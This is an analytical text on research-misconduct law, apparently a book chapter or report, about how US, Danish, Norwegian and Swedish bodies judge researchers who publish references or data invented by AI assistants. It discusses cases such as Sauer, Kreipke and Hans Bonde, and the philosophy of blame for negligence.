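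In 2025, ORI declined to pursue 82 cases. It declines a case when it decides that a separate federal finding is not warranted or that the institution's own penalties are enough, and the institution's conclusion still stands. A university may therefore have punished a researcher for publishing AI-invented data without ORI announcing a finding. The annual report does not break the 82 cases down by subject.

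ORI made few misconduct findings even before chatbots existed. The Office of Research Integrity (2018) counted 14 findings in fiscal year 2015, 7 in each of the next two years and 11 in 2018, when its backlog was well over 100. There were only three in 2021, and The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* reports that a spokesperson at the time blamed pandemic closures and staffing. A staff shortage does not explain the two cases in 2025 well, because ORI closed almost 50 percent more matters that year than in 2024.

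### Relabelled graphs and reused images

ORI's first finding of 2026 was against Daniel Andrade, formerly a cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma. According to Retraction Watch, Andrade relabelled data from a cell line as data from tissue grown from cancer patients. Andrade gave a graph of the relabelled data to a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a grant, who put it in an application. Andrade also joined image panels from unrelated experiments to make them look like one.

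In March, ORI found that Chen-Yeh Ke, a former postdoctoral fellow at Mount Sinai in New York, had intentionally falsified images in a manuscript and reported the results in two grant progress reports. According to Retraction Watch's *Former Mount Sinai postdoc falsified images in grant updates, ORI says*, Ke's supervisor and two postdocs discovered the manipulation while going over a draft. The supervisor reported it, and nobody submitted the manuscript for publication.

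Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction* describes the year's third finding, which was against Fernández, a former Rice University scientist, over accusations more than a decade old. All three cases concern work done before chatbots were widely used.

Rules that require intent work well for image cases. Presenting the same image as the result of two different experiments is evidence of falsity, and splicing an image takes deliberate work, so the Office of Research Integrity calls image manipulation an "affirmative act". A committee can prove just as easily that a reference is fake, but a fake reference is much weaker evidence of what the author was thinking.

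In Andrade's and Ke's cases, ORI could identify who had altered the data, and it made its findings against them rather than the scientists who had relied on their work. When an AI assistant invents a dataset, the only people ORI can pursue are those who used or reported it. The closest precedents are cases in which the judge did not determine who had made the false material.

### Frank Sauer and the alleged saboteur

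ORI charged Frank Sauer, a biochemist at the University of California at Riverside, over false images in three papers and seven grant applications to NIH. Many of these presented one image as the result of different experiments. Sauer admitted that the images were false but denied falsifying them.

The Departmental Appeals Board's *Recommended Decision Granting Summary Judgment* (2017) describes how Sauer's explanation for the false data kept changing. He first told his university that some of the supposed manipulation was distortion from converting images for print, and that other problems were honest errors. He later produced an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to have sabotaged his research in revenge. Then came a statement from the man called Rune Dreser, who said his group had manipulated the data as part of a campaign against gene technology in Germany. The notary's office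 told ORI that the seal and signature on the statement were probably forged.

ORI had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a hearing, so Judge Leslie Rogall had to assume that Sauer's sabotage story was true. Rogall still ruled against him, holding that who had falsified the images "is not material", because the definition of fabrication includes reporting made-up data and Sauer had adopted the data as his own by reporting them. Even on Sauer's account, Rogall considered him at least reckless, because he had submitted the papers and applications without making sure that they were true, and the flaws should have been apparent to him if he had reviewed the data carefully.

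The ruling that it doesn't matter who made the images applies readily to AI assistants, but Rogall's reasoning on recklessness is harder to use now, because the 2024 rule requires indifference to a known risk and the victim of a secret saboteur doesn't know the images are at risk. A committee that believed Sauer's story today would need evidence that he suspected something to find him reckless, and a finding that the problem "should have been apparent" would not be enough. The user of an AI assistant has a weaker excuse than a victim of sabotage, because the user knows where the material came from.

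Rogall also reasoned that false images in so many papers and applications could not be an isolated honest mistake. Two invented references in one introduction would not support the same inference, but an author who reported invented data in several applications would find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

### Christian Kreipke and the lead author

Christian Kreipke studied brain injury at Wayne State University in Detroit. ORI charged him with 64 uses of falsely labelled images and graphs in grant applications, articles, posters and a book. In a 2018 decision published by HHS, a judge found that Kreipke had recklessly "caused or permitted" 23 instances of misconduct. The judge also found that ORI had not proved that he labelled any image falsely, or that he used any of them intentionally or knowingly.

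ORI could not establish who had applied the false labels. Everyone in the laboratory had access to all of its computers, including the one in Kreipke's office. His former supervisor, an expert in the technique used for some of the images, refused to be interviewed. A laboratory whose members share one chatbot account would have the same problem, because the log would contain the prompt but might not identify who wrote it.

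The judge also gave Wayne State's investigation report little weight because ORI had not submitted the exhibits behind it. He or she declined to rely on ORI's investigator because ORI had not established the investigator's qualifications. A university that concludes an AI assistant invented a dataset should therefore send ORI the chat log and the original files along with its report. If the researcher appeals, someone with the right expertise will have to explain them.

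In its case against Kreipke, ORI argued that recklessness covered a researcher who "knew or should have known" of an increased risk that material was false. Under its narrower 2026 guidance, it is no longer enough that the researcher should have known.

Goldstein (2018), in *Are you liable for misconduct by scientific collaborators?*, explains what the decision meant for co-authors. Richard Goldstein is a lawyer who defends accused scientists, so he has reason to stress the danger to them. On his reading, trusting a colleague is no defence, even though scientists commonly do it. One witness had known a collaborator for 25 or 30 years and would have accepted the other laboratory's work without question, but the judge did not accept such trust as an excuse. Authors are not presumptively liable for false material just because their name is on a paper, but a principal investigator or first author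 is presumably responsible for its content. All 23 instances were in Kreipke's own grant applications, or in articles and posters on which he was first author.

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher gives measurements to an AI assistant, which makes up the results, as in the data case. The postdoc is the paper's first author. The professor who runs the laboratory and holds the grant is the last author, as is usual for a senior scientist in biomedical research. A statistician who advised on one figure is a middle author.

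Under the 2018 decision, the postdoc and the professor are presumably responsible, and the statistician is not. The professor's trust in the postdoc would not be a defense. A professor who never asked to see the data file could be reckless under Goldstein's reading, even without knowing that the postdoc had used an assistant.

A committee that applies the 2024 definition must also show that the professor knew of a risk that the results were fabricated. A professor who knew about the assistant but believed it only ran standard calculations might not have thought of this risk. A misconduct finding is a real danger for a professor who has seen an assistant invent figures in an earlier analysis, or who has learned that people in the laboratory paste its output into spreadsheets and do not keep the original files. Kreipke knew something similar about his own laboratory.

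### Sanctions

ORI's heaviest usual sanction is debarment, which excludes a person from grants and contracts across the federal government for a period of years. ORI can also require a supervision plan for research funded by the Public Health Service, or bar someone from advising the Service or reviewing its grant applications.

Fernández received a 15-year debarment. Andrade and Ke each received three years of supervision and a ban on advisory work. ORI proposed debarring Kreipke for ten years, but the judge reduced this to five, beginning in July 2018 according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2018). Sauer received a five-year ban on advisory work, timed to coincide with a debarment the National Science Foundation had already imposed.

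A finding of recklessness can bring a heavier sanction than a finding of intent. Kreipke was only reckless but lost access to federal funding for five years, while Ke acted intentionally and can still work on federal grants under supervision. The scale of the cases probably explains much of the difference. Kreipke's false images were in published articles and grant applications, while Ke's manuscript never left the laboratory. Ke also did not contest the sanctions.

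In Sauer's case, ORI treated four things as aggravating factors: intent or knowledge, a continuing pattern, damage to the scientific record and a refusal to accept responsibility. Most of these would not apply to an author who reported one AI-invented dataset, withdrew it and admitted what had happened, but they might apply to one who blamed the software through several years of appeals.

### The missing AI cases

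None of ORI's first three findings of 2026 concerns material that an AI assistant invented. ORI mentioned no decided case of this kind when it announced its guidance on generative AI in August 2026, and neither did Ankura in its commentary. These omissions are only weak evidence that no federal finding exists. Cases at the National Science Foundation, whose inspector general investigates separately, do not appear in ORI's figures.

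In May 2026, NIH staff wrote that they had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools that affect the integrity of research NIH supports. The Office of Research Integrity has since funded work on AI-generated fake citations through its 2026 grants. There are several reasons why such problems might not yet have led to a misconduct finding.

Many cases fall outside ORI's jurisdiction because it can act only where the Public Health Service funded the research or received an application to fund it. Many of the papers in the *Lancet* audit probably had no such connection. But NIH funds a great deal of biomedical research, so the limit on jurisdiction can explain why findings would be rare, not why there would be none.

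For now, delay is the best explanation. ORI opens a case only when it receives an institution's completed investigation report. An anonymous complaint about Sauer arrived in October 2011, and the judge ruled in May 2017. In Kreipke's case, more than seven years passed between the complaint and the debarment. Andrade did not contest the sanctions, but the finding still came in February 2026, more than six years after Andrade submitted the earlier of the two applications in November 2019. If a fabrication from early 2023 took as long to resolve, the finding would come in 2029.

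Even after the delays have passed, most invented references would not lead to a finding, because ORI counts references as data only in work such as literature reviews.

State of mind is a further obstacle, which the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) calls "one of the most challenging issues" that committees and officials face. When an institution has already punished someone for unchecked AI output, ORI can avoid a dispute over recklessness by declining to pursue the case. NIH can also act without waiting for such a dispute to end. If AI use is discovered after an award, NIH's policy, as quoted by Ohio State, allows it to refer the case to ORI and at the same time disallow costs or suspend the grant.

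If delay were the only obstacle, findings about invented references should begin to appear towards the end of the decade. Because of the other obstacles, the early federal findings are more likely to be against researchers who asked an assistant for false data and presented them as real. Those cases don't require a new interpretation of "data", and the prompt may be enough to prove intent.

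## Negligence and gross negligence

Danish law allows a finding of research misconduct for gross negligence. Denmark's misconduct board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, therefore did not have to prove that anyone had noticed a risk when it decided its two AI cases in 2025.

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Gross negligence is a serious failure of this kind, though there is no formula for how serious it must be. Unlike recklessness, neither requires the person to have noticed the risk. In the review case, an author who knows that chatbots invent studies and doesn't care whether some of the 100 are false is reckless. An author who never thought of that possibility is negligent, and perhaps grossly so, because trying to open the studies would have revealed that 5 don't exist.

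A negligence standard makes misconduct much easier to prove, because a committee can compare the author's conduct with what a careful researcher would have done. It can find fault even if it accepts that the author did not know about the fabrication.

### Which countries' rules reach this far

| Country | Rule | Minimum state of mind for a finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal health rule | Recklessness |
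| Denmark | Research Misconduct Act | Gross negligence |
| Norway | Research Ethics Act | Gross negligence |
| Sweden | Act on responsibility for good research practice | Gross negligence |
| Germany | Procedural rules of the German Research Foundation, the main public funder | Gross negligence |
| Japan | Education ministry guidelines of 2014 | Serious neglect of a researcher's basic duty of care |
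| Australia | Australian Code for the Responsible Conduct of Research, 2018 | Negligence, if the breach is serious |

Australia formally has the lowest threshold, but the difference from Denmark may be small. A Danish board must find that the carelessness was serious, while an Australian university can find misconduct on ordinary carelessness if the breach of the code was serious. Two invented references in an introduction would probably not count as misconduct in either country.

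Unlike the American rules, the German funder's rules list incorrect statements in funding proposals alongside invented data, so a German committee could consider a reference invented by an AI assistant in a proposal without first deciding whether it was data. Norway's act also covers other serious breaches of research ethics, but Norwegian committees need clearly more than a bare balance of probabilities to establish the facts.

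In Germany and Australia, universities investigate most cases themselves and usually keep their reasoning private. The Danish and Norwegian boards publish their reasoning, and Sweden's national board, Npof, has decided several cases involving suspected AI use.

Npof judges each author of a work separately. In *Beslut ifråga om oredlighet i forskning* (2024), on a case from the Karolinska Institute, it found misconduct by four authors and cleared sixteen. It also found misconduct in a Lund University doctoral thesis with 14 fabricated references, according to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*. The author denied using AI and kept the doctorate. Swedish law requires at least gross negligence for a finding of misconduct, so the board must have considered the fault serious whether or not a chatbot had produced the references.

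Npof dismissed a case in September 2026 against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, over alleged hallucinated references in her book *The AI Paradox*. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Dignum denied the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The board also turned away a complaint about a professor's partly AI-generated expert opinion as outside its remit. That professor had already resigned from the assignment and given up the fee, according to Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026).

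### Eight references that a consultancy supplied

The Danish board decided its first AI case on February 24, 2025. The accused researchers had taken part in a research funding application with 20 partners and several research topics. An outside consultancy was in charge of the application and wrote its introduction, which contained eight references that generative AI had invented. The application did not disclose the use of AI. The accused had not written any of the introduction and were not responsible for writing it. They had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their internal guidelines required.

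The board held that the references were fabrication, but that the accused had not acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It gave most weight to the nature of the references, their place in the application and the division of work among the partners, including the consultancy's responsibility for the introduction.

In the same ruling, the board made the general remark that AI tools' tendency to generate false answers must be regarded as a known problem. This did not count decisively against the researchers it cleared, presumably because they had not used the tool themselves.

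A later Danish case, unrelated to AI, helps explain why. In December 2025 the board considered the case of a doctoral student whose thesis included a declaration of how much each co-author had contributed to an article. The board found falsification in the declaration but no gross negligence. The student had neither known nor had reason to believe that a co-author saw the division of work differently, and had tried several times to contact them. Under this approach, a researcher who is unaware of a problem can still be grossly negligent if they had reason to suspect one. If chatbots are known to invent things, anyone who uses one has such a reason, but someone who reads a consultancy's text may not, unless they know how the consultancy wrote it.

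In the February ruling, the board judged the researchers, although whoever used the AI tool was presumably the most careless person involved. A research group that pays someone else to write its introductions may therefore be safer from a misconduct finding than a group that writes its own. In a future case, the board could limit this advantage by considering whether the researchers had asked their consultancy about its use of AI.

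### Hans Bonde's manuscript

Hans Bonde, a sports historian, was a professor at the University of Copenhagen until January 2025. He submitted a journal manuscript whose introduction contained ten invented passages and references. One reference was to a work by "John Doe", the English placeholder name for an unidentified person. The journal's editor noticed the errors, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript.

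On May 9, 2025, the board unanimously found that Bonde had committed research misconduct, its first such finding in a case about AI. *Anerkendt dansk professor brugte falske kilder* (B.T., 2026), which summarizes the *Kristeligt Dagblad* story that named Bonde, quotes the central part of the decision. Given the character and extent of the instances and Bonde's own response to the case, the board found that he had constructed the passages "at least" through gross negligence. Because gross negligence was enough for a finding of misconduct, the board did not decide whether he had acted intentionally.

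Bonde admitted a mistake and attributed it to personal pressure and stress. The board said such circumstances generally do not affect its judgement of a person's state of mind. It also counted his long experience as a researcher against him. Bonde told *Kristeligt Dagblad* that this was the first time he had used AI in research. He called the inventions "absurd" and said they could not have done any harm because anyone could see they were fiction.

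| | Grant application, February 2025 | Bonde's manuscript, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented material | 8 references | 10 passages with references |
| Where it appeared | Introduction | Introduction |
| Who was responsible for that text | An outside consultancy | The accused researcher |
| Checking before submission | The accused reviewed the whole application | The accused missed a work by "John Doe" |
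| Disclosure of AI use | None | None |
| Gross negligence | No | Yes, at least |

Responsibility for the text explains most of the difference in outcomes. Bonde had used the tool, knew which passages came from it and was best placed to look up the references. Number and place are nearly the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

The board repeated its remark about a known problem in Bonde's case, where the remark matters more. Under the US health rule, a committee would have had to show that Bonde himself knew that AI tools invent references, and his inexperience with AI would have been relevant evidence. The Danish board did not need to show this and asked, in effect, what a researcher in his position ought to have known.

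The law professor Thomas Riis reaches the same result without any assumption about AI. According to University Post, he compares a chatbot's reference to one that a colleague passes on. A researcher must still consult the original source before citing either one. On this view, Bonde's experience was properly held against him, because a professor has had decades to learn that rule, even if he only recently started using chatbots.

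The number of inventions is also better evidence of negligence than of intent. All ten may have come from a single request, but each gave the author another chance to notice that something was wrong.

Under the Danish approach, the author in the background case was probably negligent but not grossly so, if the two references looked plausible and stood among many real ones. The author in the review case is more likely to be found grossly negligent, because entering results from 100 studies without opening them falls far below what reviewers normally do. In the data case, the board's remark would help establish gross negligence, since it covers false answers of every kind. A researcher could reply that AI assistants are much less widely known to invent numbers than to invent references.

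Even if the rules do not require intent, the board must still prove that someone fabricated data. In another case from December 2025, a researcher had reported nine animals per experimental group, but the files did not contain data from that many. The board thought the researcher might have measured the same animals several times and mistakenly counted each measurement as a separate animal. The records were too poor to rule this out, so the board did not find misconduct. An author who lost the chat log and the original file could benefit from the same uncertainty.

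### Ordinary negligence: the Norwegian student and professor

Norway's national commission has described ordinary negligence in more detail. In March 2026 it overturned the misconduct findings against the doctoral student and the professor in the case of the six invented references. This meant it did not need to consider their state of mind, but it did so anyway.

The institution's own ethics committee had taken a harsher view, holding that errors on this scale went beyond ordinary negligence whatever their cause. It also thought it clearly more likely than not that AI had produced the references, whereas the commission thought the cause remained unclear. In the ruling on the student, Granskingsutvalget held that authors must check their work before publication carefully enough to catch such errors, however they arise. It found the student negligent for failing to do so.

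The commission weighed several circumstances:

- **Number.** Five of the references were in one article, which gave the student more opportunity to notice them.
- **Plausibility.** The references looked real and named known researchers in the field, which was mitigating to some extent.
- **Inexperience.** The student was still in training, worked part-time in another job and rarely took part in the research group. The commission gave this no weight, because students learn to cite sources correctly long before they start a doctorate.

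The professor argued that academics do not check their co-authors' references, and had asked the institution's pro-rector for research, who admitted never having done so. Granskingsutvalget rejected this defence in its separate ruling on the professor. It relied on the authorship recommendations of medical journal editors, under which every author is accountable for the whole work. It added that a person who is both supervisor and co-author has a stricter duty of care than someone who is only one or the other. It concluded that the professor had shown "a certain degree" of negligence.

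In an earlier case, the commission had found a supervisor and co-author grossly negligent for failing to discover plagiarism. It said it judged the professor more mildly here because invented references of this kind were a less serious breach, so it expected less of him or her in detecting them. This reasoning makes more sense if it means that supervisors should take more trouble to prevent the worst types of error. It is odd if it means that the duty to check a list depends on what the list contains, because the professor could not have known before checking whether it contained a harmless slip or a serious fabrication.

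Like the Danish board, the commission expects more care from researchers with long careers, but it does not expect less than the common minimum from those with short ones. Holding inexperienced researchers to that minimum is defensible for looking up references, which is a basic skill. It would be harder to defend for an analysis that only an experienced statistician could have recognised as invented.

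### Bonde's attempts to reopen the case

Bonde first asked the board to reconsider in September 2025, and it refused in November because he had presented no new information. He asked again in 2026 with the help of Jonas Christoffersen, a lawyer working unpaid. Christoffersen concedes that the new request contains no new facts either. The request relies on a 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, which concludes that the ruling is invalid. According to University Post, Bonde's side wants the board to send the case to the university's own committee, which could treat his mistakes as questionable research practice instead of misconduct.

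The request contains four arguments. Three concern the meaning of "data", Bonde's state of mind, and the seriousness of the mistake. The fourth is that such a far-reaching decision needs a very solid basis, which Christoffersen thinks the board did not have.

When Bonde submitted the manuscript, he was in what Christoffersen calls an "entirely exceptional and difficult personal situation", which a doctor and a psychologist documented in statements. Christoffersen argues that nobody can judge how negligent a person was without considering how they were doing at the time. He also objects that the board handled the case entirely in writing and never heard Bonde's own account.

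The board mentioned the circumstances but decided that they did not change its conclusion. Its rule about stress was not new. In a May 2026 ruling on a plagiarised thesis, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed cited two of its 2021 decisions for the practice of disregarding the circumstances of a doctoral project. The student's supervisor had seen the plagiarism screening results and advised submitting the thesis, but the board held that even this could not affect its judgement of the student's state of mind.

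Consistent practice is a reasonable answer to the charge of unfair treatment, but not to Christoffersen's main point. A general rule against considering pressure makes sense for deadlines and lost sleep, which most researchers could plead, but less so for a medically documented illness, which may reduce a person's ability to take care. If the board gave Bonde's medical evidence no more thought than an ordinary complaint about workload, his lawyer has a good argument.

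**Seriousness.** Bonde's side argues that the invented passages changed nothing in the research and points out that the manuscript was never published. It compares the case with a December 2025 ruling in which the board did not find misconduct in a doctoral thesis with 38 instances of plagiarism.

The comparison helps Bonde less on negligence than it may seem. In that ruling, the thesis author explained that the passages dated from early in the project and that they had mistaken the wording for their own when they returned to it three years later. They also mentioned sleepless final months, and the supervisor confirmed the pressure. Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed still found that the author had also been at least grossly negligent. It did not find misconduct because it considered the plagiarism of minor importance, as it was mainly in a background chapter and did not touch the analysis.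 The board sent the case to the institution as possible questionable research practice, which is the outcome Bonde is asking for.

The comparison is stronger on importance. Two other thesis rulings suggest that the board cares more about where plagiarism appears than how often it occurs. In March 2025 it found misconduct in a thesis with only nine plagiarised passages, because some were in the analysis and reflection. In the May 2026 case it also found misconduct, in a thesis with 39 plagiarised passages spread through the background, analysis and conclusions. Bonde's ten passages were all in an introduction, which looks more like a background chapter than an analysis.

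Fabrication and plagiarism damage a text in different ways. A plagiarised background chapter may mislead readers about who wrote it, but what it reports can still be true, and the original source exists. Invented passages misinform readers about earlier research and cite references they cannot follow up. Christoffersen thinks plagiarism would be worse, which is plausible if the main concern is crediting other researchers. But misconduct rules also exist to protect the reliability of the research record, which invention harms more than plagiarism does.

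Bonde's side also argues that references so absurd could never have survived peer review. Riis says that this "is not a valid argument". The argument is relevant to how much harm the manuscript could have done, but it undermines Bonde's case on negligence, because the easier an error is to see, the more careless it is to miss it. When *University Post* asked Christoffersen whether Bonde should have spotted the errors himself, Christoffersen said that he should have, and that this was "precisely why the mistake was so stupid".

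The board's secretariat confirmed that it had received the second request, but the board had apparently not announced a decision by early December 2026. If the board refuses, Bonde can go to court. Nielsen predicts that a court would set the ruling aside, but Christoffersen is more cautious.

The outcome will matter to other researchers because Danish law does not define the boundary between negligence and gross negligence. Riis expects the boundary to emerge from decisions over time and sees no need for new provisions on AI. Riis also sees a risk that the universities' own committees, which handle the less serious cases, will differ in how they treat the use of AI. Sending Bonde's case back would move the boundary, and more AI cases would go to those committees.

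### Is it fair to blame someone for a risk they did not notice?

The dispute over Bonde's condition relates to an older one among philosophers of law, about whether people deserve blame for risks they never thought of. An author who asks a chatbot for studies and puts them in a review, without thinking to check that they exist, has not chosen to deceive anyone or to take a risk.

H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility*, gave the classic defence of blaming such people. Hart was answering lawyers such as J. W. C. Turner, who thought of negligence as a blank state of mind and saw no more reason to punish it than to punish an accident. Hart replied that people who say "I just didn't think" usually hear that they should have thought, and rightly, because paying attention is something that people are able to do. What justifies blame is that the person had a normal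 capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. Hart therefore asked two questions:

1. Did the person fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken?
2. Could this person, with their own mental and physical capacities, have taken them?

A legal system that judges people only by what a reasonable person would have done will sometimes punish people who could not have done better. Hart also suggested that negligence is gross when the precaution was so simple that even a person of modest abilities could easily have taken it.

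By this test, an author who never thought to check is seriously to blame, because searching for a title takes a minute, every trained researcher can do it, and nothing prevented the author from trying. The answer could change for someone who was seriously ill, or for an assistant whom nobody had taught to look up a source. Here Hart's account supports Bonde's lawyer, since the Danish board's practice deals well with what a reasonable researcher would have done but leaves little room for what the individual could have done. Even so, Hart would probably not excuse Bonde. When asked whether Bonde's condition meant that he could not be held responsible, Christoffersen said, "I would not go that far".

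Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2009), in *Crime and Culpability*, deny that negligence deserves blame at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for choices that show too little concern for the interests of others.
2. Whether a choice shows this depends on the risks that the person believed they were taking.
3. A person who is unaware of a risk makes no choice about it, and at that moment has nothing in mind that would prompt them to take care.
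4. Failing to notice a risk is therefore not something for which a person deserves blame.

They accept that Hart's careless person had the capacity to notice the danger, but they reply that nobody can decide to use this capacity on a danger that has not occurred to them. The author in the review case never thought "I should check whether these studies exist", and so never decided against checking.

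Alexander and Ferzan also attack the idea of the reasonable person. They argue that this imaginary person would do what the accused did if given all the accused's beliefs, and would never make a mistake if given all the facts. Any other version of the person requires an arbitrary choice of which beliefs to change. The Danish board made such a choice when it assumed that researchers know AI can make things up. A critic could ask why it did not also assume that they know how often a particular chatbot invents references on a particular subject.

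This objection is weaker for researchers than for people in general, because a profession can set standards for what its members should know and do. Researchers learn in training that they must consult a source before citing it, so the board can describe a reasonable researcher without inventing beliefs for them. An author who follows this rule out of habit will also discover false studies, even if it never occurs to them that an AI might invent one.

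A similar reply applies to their argument about choice. The author in the review case did not notice the risk of invented studies, but surely knew that they had not opened the studies, and that was a choice. Alexander and Ferzan would ask which risk the author thought it involved. If the author expected that a few results might be slightly wrong, they would blame the author for accepting this smaller risk. They would not blame the author for fabrication. On this point their position is close to the US health rule, and it would exclude a Danish finding that rests only on what a researcher ought to have known.

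In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith considers people who are to blame for their own ignorance. In one example, a doctor treats a premature baby with a high concentration of oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. The doctor did not know of the danger, but would have known after reading a recent issue of a medical journal. Smith separates the failure to read the journal, which she calls the benighting act, from the treatment, which is wrong although the doctor does not realise it. The doctor may well be to blame for not reading the journal, but it is hard to explain why they should bear any further blame for the treatment, since by then they were doing what they thought best.

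Suppose two authors ignore an invitation to the same course on AI and invented references. Each then asks a chatbot for 100 studies and publishes the results without checking them. One receives 100 real studies, and the other receives 95 real studies and 5 invented ones. If they are to blame for skipping the course, they are equally to blame, and a misconduct finding against only one of them depends on luck. Hart would take a similar view of their carelessness, since both failed to take the same simple precaution. But a board that investigates false publications will hear only about the author who published the invented studies.

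Under Smith's distinction, an author has a better excuse if the university offered no course and no one in their field had mentioned the problem, because their ignorance of chatbots may not result from any earlier fault. The author would still have to explain why they cited studies they had not opened. Riis's comparison with a colleague's reference is useful here, because citing an unopened study is a fault whether or not the author knows anything about AI.

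## Honest error, accepted practice and institutional AI policies

Danish law can treat a genuine mistake as research misconduct if gross negligence caused it. The US health rule excludes honest error and requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community for a finding of misconduct. Universities and funders have begun to write policies on AI, and committees will use them to judge whether an error was honest and whether the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice.

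### How the exclusion works

The definition of misconduct excludes honest error, so an honest error is not a lesser or excused kind of misconduct. Once an institution decides that an error was honest, it can close the case without deciding whether the author was reckless.

The rule does not define honest error. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a definition in 2023. A few commenters wanted it to mention good faith and intent and to give examples, but most thought the definition unnecessary, and the department deleted it. The department also dropped a proposal to make institutions wait until the investigation to decide whether an error was honest. Commenters had objected that the delay would be unfair to respondents and institutions.

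An institution can therefore clear an author on the ground of honest error during the inquiry, but it cannot rule on recklessness until the investigation. So it matters whether a careless mistake counts as honest error. If it does, a case about two unchecked references can end in a few months. If honest error covers only mistakes a careful person might also make, the same case may have to go to a full investigation, even though carelessness alone will not support a finding of misconduct. The shorter route seems more sensible for small cases, provided the committee looks beyond the author's own account. The rule already requires institutions to secure the records they need for an inquiry, and these should include the chat log.

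Institutions differ on whether a respondent must prove honest error. The University of Chicago's *Policy on Research Misconduct* (2026) lists it as an affirmative defence, which the respondent must prove. The federal regulations, available online in the eCFR, are less definite. They require respondents to prove their affirmative defences but don't name any, and the next sentence requires committees to give "due consideration" to credible evidence of honest error when deciding whether the institution has proved its case. On that wording, a respondent can succeed by raising enough doubt. The outcome will rarely differ, because Chicago must still prove at least recklessness.

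### The background case under ORI's factors

ORI released its guidance on honest error on September 15, 2025, eleven months before its guidance on AI. The factors listed in the honest error guidance do not mention AI, and some of them apply differently when an AI assistant made the mistake.

Under ORI's later reading, the two references in the background case are probably not data, so a federal case would fail before anyone considered honest error. But suppose a university reads "data" as broadly as the Danish board does and asks whether the author made an honest mistake.

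The Office of Research Integrity recommends examining the respondent's other papers and grant applications to see whether the problem is a single occurrence or part of a pattern. A scientist who reuses images in six papers has had to decide to do so six times, but an author who keeps taking references from the same assistant in the same way will publish invented ones at a steady rate without deciding to. If the assistant invents one reference in a hundred and the author takes 20 from it for each of ten papers, about two invented references will appear across the ten papers. Such a pattern shows a habit, but it counts against the author's honesty only if the author learned about one of the early inventions and carried on.

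Committees should also ask whether an honest mistake is scientifically plausible, for instance by checking whether the results were altered. This question favors the author, because assistants often invent references and the two in this case changed no result. But the explanation is plausible only if the author used an assistant. Someone who made up a reference by hand can now blame a chatbot, so the committee should look for a log, a draft or a browser history that supports the author's account.

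ORI's last group of examples concerns the respondent's behaviour, and the guidance does not specify whether each one counts for or against the respondent. One example is a respondent who readily admits the mistake but does not try to explain it. A scientist who cannot explain how one image came to stand for two experiments may look evasive. In the background case, though, "the assistant gave me these and I didn't look them up" may be all the author knows, and it is a complete explanation. Another example is a respondent who understands the science poorly. This is relevant to whether other researchers could easily have made the same error, as they could have in the background case.

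A third example is a respondent who "took reasonable steps to correct the data and/or ensure the accuracy" of the research. Because of the "and/or", a prompt correction after the accusation may count even if the author checked nothing before publication. This is generous, since a correction shows that the author cares about the record now but reveals little about their attitude before publication. Earlier evidence is better. If a paper cites 60 works, two of them fabricated, and the author's computer holds copies of the other 58, the author evidently opens sources as a rule and failed to check two, which would be a strong case of honest error. Without the saved copies, the committee may suspect carelessness throughout, but that is still not recklessness.

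### Can an unchecked error be honest?

Some people would say that an author who never checked an assistant's output cannot claim an honest error. The best argument for this is about what a citation implies:

1. Citing a work tells readers that the author has consulted it.
2. An author who pastes in a reference without looking it up knows that they have not consulted the work.
3. The author has therefore told readers something they know to be false.
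4. A mistake that rests on a knowing falsehood is not an honest one.

Step 1 describes an ideal, but scholars sometimes cite works they know only from an abstract or a colleague's bibliography. The argument fails between steps 3 and 4. The author misled readers about having read the work, but the allegation is that the author fabricated it, and the author may have sincerely believed it existed. An author who copies a real reference from a textbook without opening the source misleads readers in the same way, and nobody would call that fabrication.

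The argument is much stronger in the review case. The methods section of a systematic review usually describes how the studies were selected and read. If a researcher writes that two people read the full text of all 100 studies, knowing that nobody opened them, the researcher is lying about how the research was done. Even if the researcher honestly believed that the 5 invented studies existed, a committee could treat the false account of the method as fabrication or falsification in its own right, without deciding what the researcher knew about chatbots.

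The opposite view is that most such errors are honest. Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, thought so about papers with one or two invented references. *AI in research* (2026), an article from the journal publisher Frontiers, argues that not every AI-related issue should be treated as misconduct, because AI use is now the norm while the boundaries of acceptable use remain unclear. Most authors who make such errors probably do so honestly, and this has some legal force. An institution must show that misconduct is more likely than not, so it has not met its burden if it knows only that a paper contains an unchecked invention and most such inventions are innocent.

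But a committee usually knows more than that most authors are honest. Authors can sincerely believe that all their references are real and still be reckless, if they knew that some might be false and did not care to find out. A committee can therefore begin without suspicion because most authors are honest, but that is a poor reason not to read the log.

### What the research community accepts

A federal finding also requires a significant departure from accepted practices. UMass Dartmouth's *Accepted Practices* reproduces the health rule's definition. It includes practices established by the rule and by the Public Health Service's funding bodies, such as NIH, and "commonly accepted professional codes or norms" among the researchers and institutions that apply for and receive the Service's awards. Commenters found the definition too broad, but the department kept it to allow for the growing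 range of research disciplines.

Funders can create accepted practice directly, whereas a university's AI policy can at most be evidence of a professional norm. ORI likewise says that funding agencies' AI policies may inform what counts as accepted practice in some communities, while university policies may assist committees. The National Science Foundation's AI rules govern its own awards, but because it is not part of the Public Health Service, they are only indirect evidence under the Service's rule.

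The rule does not specify what has to depart from accepted practice. If it is the report, almost any undisclosed fabrication would qualify, because no field accepts the reporting of studies that do not exist. If it is the researcher's conduct, the committee must ask how a careful researcher uses and checks an assistant. On honest error, ORI advises committees to compare the respondent's practices with accepted ones, which fits the second reading. Its summary of the AI guidance fits the first a little better, because the question there is whether the research falls within accepted practice "regardless of how generative AI is used".

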